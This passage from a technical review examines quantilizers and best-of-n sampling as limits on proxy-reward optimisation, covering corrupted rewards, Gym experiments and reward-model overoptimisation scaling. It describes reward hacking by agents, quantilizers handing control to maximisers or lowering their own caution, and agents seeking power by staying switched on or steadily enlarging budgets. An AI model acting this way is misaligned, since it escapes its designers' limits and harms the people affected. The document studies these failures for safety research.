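Whether the agent randomises over actions or states also matters. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice among many actions, only one of which leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1. All the others lead to a single corrupt state that appears to give a reward of 1 but really gives 0, so an agent that adds randomness to its choice of action will nearly always end up there. The quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states, so it reaches the honest one half the time.

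In most environments, an agent can't collect high rewards by staying in one place, so the general version chooses among policies. Choosing at random from the best policies isn't enough, because they may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Instead, the agent finds policies that get their reward from separate groups of states, then picks one with probability proportional to the size of its group. The bound is weak if the agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states. The method is also impractical, because it requires estimating the value of every policy whose actions don't depend on the time. Everitt and colleagues present it only as a theoretical definition.

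They are more optimistic about quantilising in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilising agent could give up about 20% of its observed score and choose among many ways to win.

Large downstream effects would undermine the assumption that few states are corrupt. If the observed reward leaves out foreseeable effects that come with most ordinary situations, it is wrong in almost every state. The fraction of corrupt states, f, is then close to 1, and so is the limit on regret.

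### Agents that build or change agents

A capable agent may also change how it makes its later decisions. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. A successor that maximises proxy utility will usually get more of it than one that quantilizes, so the only thing that makes the agent unlikely to build a maximiser is the low base probability of doing so.

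A low risk per decision may not be low enough over a long career. In the earlier example, a person hands the task to a maximiser in one decision in ten million, and a 0.01-quantilizer does so in up to one in 100,000. Over 100,000 decisions, the chance of at least one handover is about 1% for the person and up to about 63% for the quantilizer. After one handover, the maximiser makes all the remaining decisions.

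The change could also be gradual. Programmers routinely adjust a program's settings to improve its score, so a base distribution drawn from their work will include many such adjustments. An agent that can adjust its own q could lower it from 0.5 to about 0.0005 by halving it ten times. Designers could give all such changes zero base probability, but they would have to recognise the indirect ones too, such as ordering a better trading program from a contractor. Diffractor's worst-case agent avoids part of the problem because it doesn't expect to gain by switching goals. The objection in *Embedded Agency* is strongest for an agent that judges its successors by U alone.

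### Seeking power

An agent that keeps quantilizing may still try to stay switched on and keep its options open, because this helps with many different goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that some quantilizers have this tendency. The paper's main example is a position in the video game Pac-Man where a ghost kills the player if he goes left. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple.

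Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these values to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. The table shows what a quantilizer does if its base distribution gives each outcome a probability of one third.

| q | Assignments that make survival more likely than death | Assignments that make them equally likely | Assignments that make death more likely |
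|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In general, if one set of options contains n copies of another, the assignments that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller by at least n to one. Here survival contains two copies of death, because swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit turns an assignment that favours death into one that favours survival. The average chance of survival over the six assignments is two thirds for every q, so a larger q only makes the agent's behaviour depend less on its utility function and doesn't reduce the average tendency to survive.

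The result requires a finite set of options, a uniform base distribution, and swaps that leave the full set of options unchanged. It also gives every rearrangement of a utility function equal weight, although designers don't choose goals by picking a rearrangement at random. According to the paper, the tendency is less worrying when it concerns an agent's immediate actions rather than final outcomes.

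The uniform base distribution is the most important condition. If there are a thousand ways to take control of a company and one way to do the assigned job, a uniform distribution makes taking control a thousand times as likely as doing the job. Under a distribution based on human employees, the thousand ways might have a combined probability of one in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer would choose one of them with a probability of at most one in 10,000 per decision, whatever its utility function.

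A human base distribution gives much less protection against power that accumulates through ordinary steps. Suppose a typical manager has an even chance of asking for a larger budget each month, and money helps with whatever the agent's proxy rewards. An agent that quantilizes every month with q = 0.5 will always ask. Each request is normal, but only about one manager in a million would ask 20 months in a row.

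## Experiments with quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. He quantilized whole plans instead of single steps, treating each complete game that a person had played as one action. He ranked the games by a flawed proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves in those games.

### Three flawed rewards

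The environments come from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of test problems for learning agents. Carey kept the original tasks but gave the agents a different reward from the one he used to judge them.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Human games | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (a car between two hills) | Distance to the right at each step | −1 per step until the finish | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
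| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Average forward lean of the ankle | 1 per step plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball, where it could bounce indefinitely |

The Mountain Car games came from the experimenter, and the pinball games from a public dataset. Carey and a student volunteer played Hopper for about four hours in total. (The paper credits them with 1,462 and 2,273 games, which add up to 3,735, not 3,835.)

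Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator, which copied all the human games, and with a maximiser, which learned by trial and error to get as much proxy reward as possible. He used five random seeds. The paper's methods section gives a range of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption to the results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The caption is probably right, since the discussion of the results also mentions 0.01.

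The quantilizers got more true reward than the maximisers in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks therefore holds for the maximisers but not for imitation.

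The comparison with the maximisers is weaker evidence for quantilizing than it seems, because imitation beat the maximiser by more than the quantilizers did in two of the three environments. The quantilizers' advantage there came from copying people rather than from selecting their best games.

### Why the results did not follow the theory

Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, although Carey's theorems suggest it should have worked best in Video Pinball. Of the three environments, only Video Pinball is covered by the theorems' guarantee for quantilizers, because the proxy there leaves out only a penalty, so the hidden reward is never above zero.

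Carey gives two possible reasons. His quantilizers had only a sample of human games, not the full distribution behind them, and the networks only approximated the behaviour they were meant to copy. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer had only about 38 games to learn from in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't clearly raise even the proxy reward, so the network apparently failed to reproduce whatever made the best games better.

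The quantilizer's limit on cost also fails if the network copies people badly, because the network can then make moves that no person made, especially after an earlier mistake has put it in an unfamiliar position.

The results also don't contradict the theorems, which are only about worst cases. In Hopper, the proxy happened to work well over the human games because players whose robots leaned further forward also tended to do better. Selecting for lean therefore selected good play, until the maximiser took leaning to an extreme.

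### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to approximate a quantilizer with a language model, and it requires no retraining. The language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The reward model is usually a second model trained to predict people's preferences. The base distribution is the language model's ordinary distribution of answers.

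Best-of-n sampling can return an answer only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's chance of appearing in a single draw. Best-of-n therefore has the same limit on cost as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

The two methods spread the extra probability differently. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the formula nu^(n−1) for how much more likely best-of-n makes an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of ordinary answers. This rises smoothly with u, whereas a quantilizer has a sharp cut-off. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives. If proxy utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the methods compare as follows:

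| | Best of 10 | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 10 times | 10 times |
| Expected proxy utility | 0.909 | 0.95 |
| χ² | 4.26 | 9 |
| Chance of an answer from outside the top tenth | 35% | 0% |
| Largest loss from B when σ = 100 | 206 | 300 |

Under the same cap, the quantilizer gets more proxy utility than best-of-n sampling, as Taylor proved it must. In the earlier example with an average hidden cost of k = 0.1, the best choice of n is 2, which guarantees an expected utility of about 0.47 after subtracting the hidden cost. The best quantilizer guarantees 0.55, and copying people guarantees 0.40.

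Best-of-n does slightly better if the designers limit χ² instead. A quantilizer with the same χ² as best-of-10 has q = 0.19 and an expected proxy utility of 0.905. The difference is tiny, so best-of-n is a reasonable substitute for a quantilizer under either kind of limit. It is also more practical, because nobody has to work out where the top tenth begins.

### What happens as n grows

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how large n can get before best-of-n sampling starts to do harm. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's preferences from 90,000 comparisons between pairs of answers.

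As n grew, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. The gain in true reward fitted the formula

d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

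The formula implies a slow decline. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where KL is four times as large. If the peak is at n = 100, the gain doesn't reach zero until n is about 5 million, which is far beyond the range of the experiment. Choosing too large an n therefore does fairly little harm when the errors are like those in these reward models, but the effect of a rare disaster would not follow such a smooth curve.

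Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. The highest true reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), raising M from 1,000 to a million would increase the gain by only 41%. Their theory also suggests that KL should grow with log M, which for best-of-n means raising n roughly in proportion to M.

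In both experiments, the "true" reward is just another model's score. *Whether or Where?* instead uses public data on whether answers are correct, with 32 answers to each question. It covers 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. In six of them, all involving writing computer programs, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average answer.

One of those six showed the familiar rise and fall, peaking at n = 2 and losing 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, taking the best of several answers was worse than taking one at random, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32. One of these reward models had 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

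The paper also gives a reason not to be too reassured by the other 59 combinations. If a reward model is wrong only about the top fraction δ of answers, the error can change the average result of best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. A flaw confined to the top millionth of answers therefore has almost no effect with 32 draws, but can dominate the result with several million. Tests on a finite pool of answers can't show what happens when n is larger than the pool.

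The distribution of the errors determines which pattern appears. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Even when scores follow bell curves and wrong answers score lower on average, a large n can favour wrong answers if their scores vary much more than those of correct answers. A wrong answer is then more likely than a correct one to get one of the very highest scores.

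### Choosing n

If true reward rises and then falls as n grows, the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which finds the peak using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. They tested it on 800 questions with 12,600 answers each. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores, and the proxies were much smaller models trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. HedgeTune found the peak when there was one. When more selection by the proxy only lowered the true reward, the best choice was to use the language model's answers without any selection.

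They also made an artificial proxy that was perfect except among the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where higher proxy scores meant lower true scores. When n was about 50 or more, choosing randomly among the n answers, with a suitable preference for higher proxy scores, gave about 10% more true reward than always choosing the answer with the highest proxy score.

True reward can have several turning points as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that it has at most one. Suppose that answers are correct if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 63% of the time at n = 3, 27% at n = 30, 70% at n = 250 and less than 1% at n = 5,000. A designer who stopped at the first peak would miss the second, and one who saw the recovery at 250 might wrongly conclude that more draws were safe. *Whether or Where?*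 proves the weaker claim that best-of-n has no more turning points than the curve relating true reward to score.

That paper also tests a simple cap on n. It uses half the questions in each combination to check the highest-scoring answers for problems and choose a cap, then measures the effect on the other half. In the six problematic combinations, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with n = 32. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was less than one point. The usual measure of a reward model, how often it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, was about as good as the new test at predicting where a cap would help.

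### A more pessimistic rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a single n can't always work well. They bound how far best-of-n falls short of a better way of answering, which they call the comparator. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other part is √(nε²), where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model over ordinary answers. This part grows with n, as the variance bound does, because the χ² of best-of-n is about n/2.

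With the right n, best-of-n is close to optimal if the comparator multiplies the language model's probability of each answer by at most a modest factor. For example, if one in 20 of the model's answers is correct, a comparator that always answers correctly can make each correct answer 20 times as likely, and a few dozen draws will usually include a correct one. But if the comparator makes a few answers enormously more likely, the shortfall of best-of-n may shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001 when ε = 0.001.

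The proposed alternative, inference-time pessimism, weights each answer by how far its score exceeds a threshold. This rule has the best guarantee under a χ² limit. The program uses n sample answers to estimate the threshold, then accepts or rejects answers at random according to their weights. A separate setting controls how selective it is, so increasing n makes the approximation more accurate without making the agent more extreme.

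Huang and colleagues tested this on several sets of questions, including GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answering each question once.

| Reward model | Parameters (billion) | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma | 2 | +4.1% | +5.6% |
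| Llama | 3 | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo | 7 | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic rule helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the strongest ones. Many of the differences across all of Huang and colleagues' tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because they chose its best setting but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect that best-of-n did well because each answer was either right or wrong, the case where their theory predicts it is nearly optimal.

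*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, on GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n improved and then deteriorated as n grew, while a version more cautious about unusual answers kept improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares methods by how often their answers beat a rival's. It finds that best-of-n can still exploit errors in the reward model, and proposes a variant that provably can't, though it may be too conservative in practice. *Tail Competition* (2026) proposes using only the proxy scores to decide when to stop. This requires the scores to separate right and wrong answers reasonably well, so it would be least reliable where the proxy is most misleading.

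### Testing distant effects

All of these experiments measure true reward within a single short task, for example by whether a program passes its tests or by the final score in a pinball game. Nobody measured what happened later to the people who used the answers, so the results provide no evidence about downstream effects, good or bad. Gold reward models can't supply scores for these effects, and methods such as HedgeTune can't work without such scores.

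An experimenter could study the mechanism in a simulated chaotic world, such as the toy atmosphere of slow and fast variables that Hassanzadeh and colleagues used. The agent would choose among small pushes to the fast variables. Each push would earn an immediate payoff, U, between 0 and 1, and B would be the change it caused in one of the slow variables at a later time. A simulation can restart from an identical state, so the experimenter could calculate B exactly by running it with and without the push, which is impossible for a late car trip.

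A simple program that has no information about B would supply the base distribution. The experimenter would compare imitation, quantilizers, best-of-n, the pessimistic rule and a maximiser. To vary how well the agents can forecast B, the experimenter could give each one a copy of the simulator with a small error in its starting state. The forecasts would be worse with larger errors and for later dates.

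The most informative comparison would be between different rankings:

- If agents rank pushes by U alone, and U is unrelated to B, a quantilizer should gain in U without any systematic change in B, however good its forecasts are.
- If they rank by U plus an accurate forecast of B, foresight should help.
- If the proxy instead counts later profits that cost other people twice as much, as in the earlier trading example, better foresight should make the quantilizer worse.

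In the last case, if profit has a standard deviation of 1 and U is spread evenly, the loss should start to outweigh the gain when the agent's forecasts correlate with the actual profit at very roughly 0.3. As a check, the experimenter could shuffle the forecasts among the pushes, which should remove the harm. Another version could let the agents push repeatedly, to test whether quantilizing each push lets them steer the slow variables.

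The number of runs the experiment needs would depend on the size of B. If B has a standard deviation of 1, about 80 runs of each agent would usually be enough to detect a gain of 0.45 over imitation. With a standard deviation of 100, it would take nearly 800,000 runs of each, which is feasible for a toy model but not for a detailed simulation of the weather.

Such a test could show whether the theory correctly describes real learning agents. It couldn't show how closely proxies correlate with distant effects outside the simulation, because the experimenter chooses the correlation inside it. Historical records might give some indication of the real correlation. A researcher could rank building materials or medicines by the measures people used in 1950, then compare the ranking with what is now known about their effects. With 200 independent cases, the researcher could reliably detect only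 correlations of about 0.2 or more. In the earlier worked example, the researcher would nearly always detect a correlation strong enough to cancel a 0.1-quantilizer's gain if B had a standard deviation of 1, but not if B had a standard deviation of 100.
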